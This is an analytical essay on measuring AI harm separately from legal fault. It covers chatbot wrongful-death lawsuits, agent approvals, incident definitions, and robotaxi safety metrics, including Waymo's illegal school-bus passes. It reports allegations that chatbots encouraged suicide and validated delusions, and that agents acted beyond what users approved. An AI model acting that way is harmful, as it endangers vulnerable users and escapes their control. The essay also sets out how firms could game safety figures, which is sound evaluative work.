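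An experiment suggests that following the software is the safer choice legally. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked people to judge a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm after chemotherapy. The doctor had given either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the software had recommended either that dose or the other one. Participants read that the doctor's decision had definitely caused the harm. They then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. These are the average ratings from 1,202 American adults:

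| Dose the doctor gave | Software recommended it | Software recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

For both the standard and the nonstandard dose, ratings of the doctor rose by 0.42 points when the software's advice matched the dose, although the harm and its cause were the same. Among 1,358 German adults, the increase was 0.30 points for the standard dose and 0.07 for the nonstandard one.

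If courts reason the same way, a doctor who follows a bad recommendation may not be found negligent, while the developer remains hard to sue. No one would then be recorded as at fault for the patient's injury. The ratings came from people reading a short description of one case, so they do not show how often this would happen at trial.

### What the chatbot lawsuits allege

People who use chatbots at home have no professional checking the advice, so the companies' defences often concern the user's own conduct. The best-known case is about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide. In August 2025 his family sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that the chatbot coached him to kill himself, and that OpenAI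 could have blocked conversations about self-harm, as it does requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. In a November 2025 court filing, the company argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he'd had suicidal thoughts for years before using it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). Futurism reported that OpenAI also argued in the filing that he had broken the terms of service and that his "misuse" had "caused or contributed to" the harm. OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family's complaint quoted selectively from his chats.

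Some of these arguments are about causation and others are about who should be held responsible for the harm. Misuse could reduce the damages under comparative negligence or defeat part of the claim. But a product can contribute to harm even when a person misuses it, so proof of misuse would not rule out that ChatGPT's replies contributed.

The other suits raise different defences. In a Florida case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Another Florida case was brought by a mother who sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son. The company argued that free-speech law protected its chatbot's output. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept that argument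 so early in the case and let most of the suit continue.

| Defence | What it leaves open, even if it is right |
|---|---|
| The user misused the product | Whether safer replies would have prevented the death |
| The chatbot often told the user to seek help | What effect its other replies had |
| The user was already at high risk | Whether the chatbot raised that risk further |
| The company had no duty to warn | Whether the chatbot made the attack more likely |
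| The output is protected speech | Whether that speech contributed to the harm |

The third defence comes closest to answering the causal question, because someone at high risk might have died without using a chatbot. But a bad reply is also most likely to harm people at high risk. The full transcripts could show whether Raine's state worsened after particular replies, but not what he would have done without those replies.

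A defence based on the user's conduct is weaker when someone else dies. Two suits concern a man who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. They allege that ChatGPT validated his delusions, including a belief that she was spying on him. Adams herself had not misused the product, whatever her son did wrong. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported that OpenAI had failed to stop one of the suits.

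None of these claims has yet led to a verdict, as far as public reports show. In February 2026 a California court consolidated twelve cases against OpenAI, including the Raine case (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In August the judge approved the claimants' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more private suits, filed on 14 October, that will probably join the consolidated cases. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately the same day, and Florida had already done so in June.

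In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asks people to reserve judgement while the courts establish the facts. Waiting is reasonable when judging legal fault, but the courts may never rule on causation. For example, Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health, according to a CNN report cited in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

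### When a user approves what an agent does

An AI agent carries out tasks such as sending email or changing files, and may ask the user to approve an action first. If the user agrees and harm follows, the company that provides the agent can blame the user, and its contract may support this. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) made customers responsible for all activity under their accounts. Such a term can determine whether the company or its customer pays, but other people the agent harms never agreed to it.

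Suppose an agent asks to "remove duplicate files", the user clicks yes, and the agent deletes the only copy of a client's records. The loss would not have happened without both the approval and the agent's error. The protection offered by the approval step depends on what the user could see. The user had a real chance to catch the mistake if the request listed the files, but not if it showed only those three words. An evaluator therefore needs the wording of the request, a log of what the agent did and some measure of how carefully users read such requests.

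The invented figures below, per 1,000 tasks, show what an evaluator would miss by counting every approved action as the user's fault.

| Agent | Harmful actions proposed | Share that users stop | Harmful actions carried out | Agent's recorded faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 50% | 5 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 50% | 1 | 0 |

All three have a perfect record, although A and C do equal harm and B does five times as much as either. A also depends on attentive users. If they approved everything without reading it, A would carry out ten harmful actions and C only two. Google's test drivers hid the same kind of weakness in its early self-driving cars by taking the wheel before the cars could crash.

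Approval is not a defence when an agent does something nobody approved. The state lawsuits allege that "rogue" agents can commit computer crimes or act against the user's intentions. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. The courts have not ruled on these allegations.

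### Defining an incident by contribution

Some official definitions of an AI incident do not depend on who was at fault. The OECD counts an event as an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, their rights, critical infrastructure, property, communities or the environment.

The EU's AI Act also covers harm that a system "directly or indirectly" leads to, but it sets a higher threshold for a "serious incident". Harm to health, property or the environment has to be serious, and disruption of critical infrastructure has to be serious and irreversible. Deaths count, as do breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

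The word "indirectly" matters most where a human makes the final decision. In 2025 draft guidance, the European Commission gave the example of software that misreads a medical image and leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. If the patient is seriously harmed, the incident counts even though the doctor made the decision. The software's contribution therefore stays visible even if the doctor acts as a liability sink. Under the OECD's definition, a milder injury would also count.

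A definition based on contribution can also be too broad. If someone uses a chatbot to choose a restaurant and is hit by a car on the way there, the recommendation was a but-for cause of the injury, but counting that injury would not help measure the chatbot's safety. Reviewers need a further rule, such as counting only harm that a better output would have made less likely. They could then record how confident they are in each judgment, as the Harvard reviewers did on a six-point scale.

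Better definitions do not guarantee public data. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU's reports go to different authorities, with no requirement to combine or publish them. They also think the EU definition excludes many harms that ordinary people would call serious. California's law and a New York law that takes effect in 2027 cover only a few developers and the most serious incidents.

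### Counting conversations instead of miles

Incident counts tend to rise with the number of users, so Mengesha and colleagues estimate harm and exposure separately. They first specify who is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which harmful event to count and over what period.

In their main example, exposure is the number of conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The harmful event is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. No company publishes either number, so the researchers built estimates in three steps:

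1. They estimated how many Americans used chatbots each week, which rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They multiplied this by 0.15%, the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who, according to OpenAI, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
3. They multiplied the result by the share of replies that OpenAI had judged undesirable in its own tests. They put this at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

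| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (conversations) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | 44% lower |

The total number of harmful conversations rose while the risk per conversation fell, so a company could truthfully report the falling risk while its critics truthfully reported the rising total. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues gave a 59% probability that exposure was growing while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% probability that harm per conversation was rising. The remaining 32% probability was for trends too unclear to classify.

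The fall in the harmful share depends almost entirely on OpenAI's own tests, because the user numbers appear in both harm and exposure, so errors in them largely cancel out of the ratio. If the tests did not reflect real conversations, both the 60% and the 33% could be wrong. The tests used particularly challenging conversations, so the true shares may have been lower. Mengesha and colleagues also had to assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, which is doubtful for companion chatbots designed to agree with their users.

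A count of harmful conversations is not a count of injuries, either, since many users may have ignored a bad reply, while one reply may have contributed to a death. Incident databases come closer to recording injuries but miss most of them. After removing duplicates and general articles, the researchers found one relevant case in the OECD's database for 2024 and three for 2025. If 0.15% of the 900 million people who used ChatGPT each week in February 2026 had such conversations, that would be 1.35 million people a week. The recorded cases and the lawsuits can't show how often these people are harmed.

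For some harms, the denominator is missing. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify trends in cyberattacks or deepfake scams because attackers do not report their attempts and failed attacks often go unnoticed. For voice-cloning fraud, they could estimate how many people might be exposed but not how many fraudsters had targeted.

Companies that hold chat transcripts could do better by copying the Harvard study's method. Independent reviewers could read a random sample of conversations, with safeguards for users' privacy, and judge whether the chatbot contributed to harm separately from whether anyone breached a duty. Transcripts rarely show what happened afterwards, so the reviewers would also need follow-up interviews or health records from users who consented.

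### Choosing the alternative

To estimate counterfactual harm reduction, an evaluator also has to choose an alternative to compare the system with. A driverless car usually replaces a human driver, but a chatbot might replace a doctor, a search engine or nothing at all.

| System | Workable alternative | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Medical decision tool | The same clinicians without the tool | Injuries per patient treated |
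| Chatbot giving health advice | A search engine, a clinician or no advice, according to what users would have done | Injuries per health problem |
| Chatbot giving emotional support | No chatbot, a search engine that shows crisis lines, or a trained counsellor | Self-harm among similar users over the same period |
| Agent | The user or a human assistant doing the task | Harm per completed task, including approved actions |

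Two recent lawsuits suggest comparing the same chatbot with different alternatives. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing their daughter's anti-seizure medicine. The natural comparison is with a clinician, who would normally plan such a change. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a man alleges that the chatbot's advice made him delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. His claim implies that he would have sought care sooner without a chatbot.

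The Raine case is harder. A search engine could have shown Raine a crisis line and would not have kept up a long personal conversation. In a filing quoted in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI says he told ChatGPT that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. If so, he might not have found a supportive adult even without a chatbot. Having no chatbot might still have been safer than receiving the replies his family describes.

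An evaluator can average the harm rates of the alternatives across a population, weighting each by how many users would have chosen it. Suppose that for every 10,000 health problems, 3 people are harmed if they see a clinician, 9 if they use a search engine, 12 if they get no advice and 6 if they use the chatbot.

| Users | Would have seen a clinician | Would have searched | Would have had no advice | Expected harm without the chatbot | Effect of the chatbot |
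|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor access to doctors | 20% | 50% | 30% | 8.7 | 2.7 fewer harmed |
| Good access to doctors | 70% | 20% | 10% | 5.1 | 0.9 more harmed |

The same chatbot reduces harm in one group and increases it in the other. A survey could ask users what they would have done without the chatbot, although their answers may be inaccurate. For medical tools and agents, researchers could randomly assign patients or tasks to be handled with or without the system and count the harm in each group.

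Such a trial would be harder to justify for people in a suicidal crisis, since it might withhold help from some or expose others to a harmful chatbot. A company could instead compare two sets of safeguards, both of which it had good reason to think were safe, and follow up with users who agreed to take part. That would show which safeguards work better, but not whether the users would be safer without the chatbot.

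## Reporting fault, causal contribution and harm reduction separately

An evaluator can count both blame and harm. Koopman objects to using blame as a filter but would accept it as a second metric, alongside a count of all harm per mile. Comparing the two could show whether a fleet had made the roads safer or had only shifted blame to human drivers.

Koopman lists six problems that a blame metric has to solve before anyone can rely on it, and he leaves the solutions to its supporters. The table gives one possible answer to each problem.

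| Koopman's condition | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| An objective method of assigning blame, with open review and unbiased funding | A panel chosen by the regulator reviews incidents, and all companies pay for it through a charge per mile |
| Shares of blame that make sense as a safety measure | The panel applies one written standard everywhere and lists any legal percentage separately |
| Cases that are pending or that nobody has brought yet | They count as unresolved, and the at-fault rate becomes a range |
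| Victims with little bargaining power | The panel reviews every injury, whether or not anyone makes a claim |
| Settlements that admit nothing | They count as settlements, not as findings for either side |
| A reward for defensive driving and none for shedding blame | Total harm, replays and the rate at which others hit the fleet appear beside the at-fault rate |

These answers are part of a new, untested scheme. The two metrics and the conditions come from Koopman. The practice of judging causation separately from negligence comes from the Harvard hospital study, and the method of grading evidence comes from Mengesha and colleagues. The panel, the entry rules, the three-part incident record and the treatment of open cases are new proposals.

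The panel is the weakest part. Companies would lobby over who sits on it. Its opinions on fault would have no legal force, so the record has to keep them separate from the findings of police, insurers and courts.

### What to record for each incident

Incidents should enter the record because of what happened, before anyone considers blame. For a robotaxi fleet, four kinds of event would qualify:

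- contact with a person, vehicle or object above a set level of damage, including contact within 30 seconds after the software hands over control
- a crash between other road users near one of the fleet's cars that had stopped or moved unexpectedly
- an apparent breach of a traffic rule, whether or not an officer saw it
- an obstruction of emergency services.

The last item follows *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), which defines loss broadly enough to include harm to the wider community and counts a loss regardless of blame. The paper cites 74 reports by San Francisco's fire department of robotaxis interfering with its work. Nobody had definitively shown that any of these incidents hurt someone, but delaying a fire engine can cause harm that would not appear in a crash report.

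Two reviewers would judge each incident independently, and a third would join if they disagreed. The reviewers would assess causal contribution before learning of any citation or verdict, so that the legal result could not influence them. The published record would include all their judgements, since disagreement between careful reviewers is useful information.

Here is how the record would look for two crashes that are still in dispute.

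| | Denver, August 2026 | Santa Monica, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal finding and its source | Third driver cited for following too closely (police) | None made public |
| Causal factors and who judged them | Third driver's short gap (police); the Waymo's stop (the drivers and Waymo disagree about the reason for it) | Child running into the road (NTSB and NHTSA, preliminary); the car's speed near a school (Koopman) |
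| Replay result and its baseline | None published | An attentive human also approaching at 17 mph would have hit her at 14 mph (Waymo); no published replay starts earlier |

A company could truthfully call the Denver car blameless by citing only the first row. The other two rows show that nobody has published a test of whether the crash would have happened with a different driver in the Waymo's place.

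### What to record for the fleet

For the whole fleet, the evaluator would publish:

- all harm per mile at each level of severity, beside a named human benchmark and with a 95% range
- the rate at which the fleet's cars start conflicts that end in crashes, and the rate at which others hit them
- rule violations per opportunity, such as illegal passes per 1,000 stopped school buses encountered
- at-fault crashes as a range, with unresolved cases counted first as cleared and then as at fault
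- mileage by month, place and software version.

Each figure also needs a grade for the evidence behind it. Mengesha and colleagues use four grades: direct measurement, an estimate pieced together from partial sources, expert judgement, and no estimate. They give no estimate when experts cannot agree or when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. A result that combines several figures gets the grade of the weakest one, so a comparison between an exact crash count and a guessed benchmark would be graded as a guess.

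For a chatbot or an agent, conversations or completed tasks would replace miles, and reviewers would judge a random sample of them.

### Two fleets that change places

Two invented fleets show why the figures have to be reported together. Fleet A has 2.4 injury crashes per million miles, none of which are its fault. Fleet B has 0.8, of which 0.2 are its fault. Human drivers have 2.0, of which 1.0 are their fault.

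| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault injury crashes | A (0) | B (0.2) | Humans (1.0) |
| Share of injury crashes blamed on others | A (100%) | B (75%) | Humans (50%) |
| All injury crashes | B (0.8) | Humans (2.0) | A (2.4) |

Fleet A scores best on both measures of blame but worst on harm. If each mile replaces a mile of human driving, Fleet B prevents 1.2 injury crashes per million miles, while Fleet A adds 0.4. Over 100 million miles, a city that chose Fleet B over Fleet A would have 20 more at-fault injury crashes but 160 fewer injury crashes overall.

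The earlier formula for total harm, H = I + c(1 − a) + P, can show where the difference comes from. These values fit the totals:

| | Initiated, I | Conflicts others start, c | Share avoided, a | Not avoided, c(1 − a) | Provoked, P | Total, H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.0 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Fleet A | 0 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Fleet B | 0.2 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

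On these values, A never starts a conflict and handles other people's mistakes as well as a human does, but it provokes more crashes than it saves. The totals do not prove this, because A would have the same 2.4 crashes and the same clean fault record if it provoked no crashes and avoided only 76% of the conflicts that others started. In that case, its engineers would need to improve its reactions instead of its braking.

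Replays could distinguish the two explanations by varying when an ordinary human takes over from A. Under both, the human would have avoided 1.4 of the 2.4 crashes. If A reacts poorly, a replay would show this reduction even if the human took over after the conflict had begun. If A provokes crashes with unnecessary stops, the human would have to take over before the stop, because few of the crashes might still be avoidable once A had braked.

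A might not even have a lower at-fault rate than B. A would have 240 injury crashes in 100 million miles. If fault were still unresolved in 40 of them, A's at-fault rate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4 per million miles, a range that includes B's 0.2.

### Meeting several limits at once

Fleet B's low total does not settle whether it is safe enough. Its 20 at-fault crashes in 100 million miles might have nothing in common, or all of them might involve children on crossings. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that automated cars cut US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that everyone who dies is a child in a marked school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He doubts that the public would accept this, even with 30,000 fewer deaths a year.

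Koopman concludes that safety means meeting several limits at once, so a very good result on one cannot make up for failing another. A fleet should do no more harm than comparable human-driven vehicles, avoid crashes as well as a competent professional driver would, and add no substantial risk for any identifiable group. It should obey the road rules unless it has a good reason not to, have no unresolved safety defects, and do nothing that would make a human driver lose their licence. It should also conform to industry standards and not increase the risk of the transport system as a whole.

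His thought experiment is better evidence about public opinion than about what a regulator should do, since banning those cars would lead to 30,000 more deaths a year. But a regulator would rarely have to choose between banning the cars and leaving them as they are. The deaths involving these cars have an obvious common cause, so the regulator could require the company to fix it. Koopman accepts that meeting the other limits might save somewhat fewer lives at first, so his approach still involves trade-offs. Whoever sets each limit makes those trade-offs, and a pass or fail result hides them, so an evaluator should also publish the measured value and who set the limit.

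### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo has a low injury rate but has repeatedly broken a law that protects children. On 22 September 2025, one of its cars in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it and past its extended stop arm while students were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports no crash or injury. The agency learned of the incident from the media and thought similar incidents were very likely, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

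The Austin school district then checked its own video. It had fitted cameras to all 519 buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reported that the district found 20 illegal passes, none of which its bus drivers had reported. In one of the Austin cases, a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal. The Los Angeles district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented violations around its buses, but that means little unless it looked as carefully as Austin did.

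Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed to avoid obstructing buses. After an update changed how the software predicted other vehicles' movements, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting Waymo was in the school bus's way, and drove on. Most of the fleet received the update in mid-September. FOX 7 Austin reported that the district's count began in the first week of classes in August, so this fault may not explain all the passes if any happened that early.

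Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected systems between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. By then it knew of 12 citations related to the problem and no collisions. Before deciding on the recall, its safety board had looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses.

In a further violation on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students and asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were active. The worker, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB had published only preliminary facts and had not determined a probable cause when School Bus Fleet ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* in March 2026.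 Because the remote worker was part of Waymo's service, the mistake belongs in the fleet's record whether a person or the software made it.

The NTSB later added a violation from 25 March to its inquiry, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In November, NHTSA's recall query covered 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the fix. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

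It is unclear whether Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses more often than human drivers do. Five human-driven vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman reports Waymo's position that its cars were better than human drivers from the start, but he roughly estimates that they were perhaps ten times worse. To calculate a rate, outsiders need to know how many stopped buses Waymo's cars encountered. Twenty passes would be 1% of 2,000 encounters but 0.01% of 200,000.

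### Why a low injury rate does not excuse the violations

The absence of injuries shows little about how dangerous the passes were. If 20 passes cause no collision, the collision risk per pass could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The true risk is probably much lower, but a fleet that kept passing buses would eventually encounter a child who had stepped out because the bus's lights were flashing.

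Waymo's low injury rate also doesn't depend on passing stopped school buses. Its cars could stop for the buses and still avoid crashes at intersections and with pedestrians. Even if breaking a rule did reduce crashes, it might not be acceptable. Koopman and Widen imagine a car programmed to roll through stop signs when the way looks clear, which gets hit from behind less often as a result. They think people would still regard rolling through the signs as an unreasonable risk, partly because the car might fail to detect a pedestrian.

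The harder question is whether Waymo should have stopped driving in Austin at times when children were travelling. The school district asked it to, and NHTSA asked whether it would. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company refused and said its recent fixes were enough. A reader of Koopman's article asked whether saving many lives overall might justify a system being worse in a few rare situations.

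Suspending the service would have shifted miles to human drivers. At the rates Waymo gives for Austin, each 100,000 miles shifted would be expected to add about 0.27 injury crashes. That is a reasonable argument against a long suspension, but Koopman points out that Waymo could instead have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to keep away from the buses. Either might have protected the children while keeping most of the safety benefit.

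Koopman adds that a human who broke this law dozens of times would probably have lost their licence, and he suggests a points system for automated fleets. A fixed number of points would be unfair to a fleet that drives as many miles as thousands of people. A limit on violations per stopped bus encountered would avoid that problem and could still get the software taken off school routes before anyone was hurt.

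### How companies could game the figures

A company could replay only the crashes that suit it. Suppose a careful reference driver would have avoided 60 of a fleet's 100 crashes. If the company replays only the other 40, it can truthfully report that the reference driver would have crashed in every replay. Readers could spot the omission by comparing the 40 replays with the 100 eligible incidents. To prevent selective reporting, the panel should choose the crashes at random and require each one to be replayed from both an early and a late starting point.

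The choice of benchmark can have an equally large effect. Koopman (2024) notes that deaths per mile vary 3.4-fold between US states, and that a 60-year-old driver is about 3.5 times as safe as a 16-year-old. A fleet no safer than drivers in the safest state could therefore report 71% fewer deaths by comparing itself with drivers in the most dangerous state. Reviewers should suspect that a company chose its benchmark to look safer if the benchmark changes from one report to the next, or if the benefit disappears under another reasonable benchmark. They can check this only if the company publishes its raw counts and mileage.

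Withheld evidence is harder to deal with because outsiders do not know what it contains. Bot Mutiny notes that NHTSA's filing on the school buses marks the total number of incidents as confidential. Cruise's shortened video showed how much an omission can change who appears to be at fault. The record should state who holds the video and data for each incident and whether the panel has seen them.

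The panel can also calculate how much the missing evidence could matter. Suppose a fleet has 40 crashes, and the panel sees full video of 30 and judges the fleet's car the main contributor in four of them. Depending on the other ten, the fleet's car was the main contributor in between 10% and 35% of all the crashes. If the company releases video of minor bumps but not of serious injuries, readers should give more weight to the upper figure.

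Small numbers can mislead even when everyone is honest. These are the results that fleets A and B would have if their crashes exactly matched their true rates:

| Fleet | After 5 million miles | 95% range per million miles | After 100 million miles | 95% range per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 injury crashes | 1.2–4.2 | 240 injury crashes | 2.1–2.7 |
| B | 4 injury crashes | 0.2–2.0 | 80 injury crashes | 0.6–1.0 |

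After 5 million miles, the ranges overlap, and neither fleet is clearly different from human drivers. B would still have a 37% chance of no at-fault crashes, so both companies might be advertising a perfect record. After 100 million miles, A is clearly worse than human drivers and B is clearly better.

Those ranges assume that the software stays the same. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles before an update made them start passing stopped school buses, and the problem couldn't be seen in the earlier data. A company could hide the effect of a bad update by combining all its mileage, so the evaluator should also publish results for each major software version, even though the ranges will be wider.
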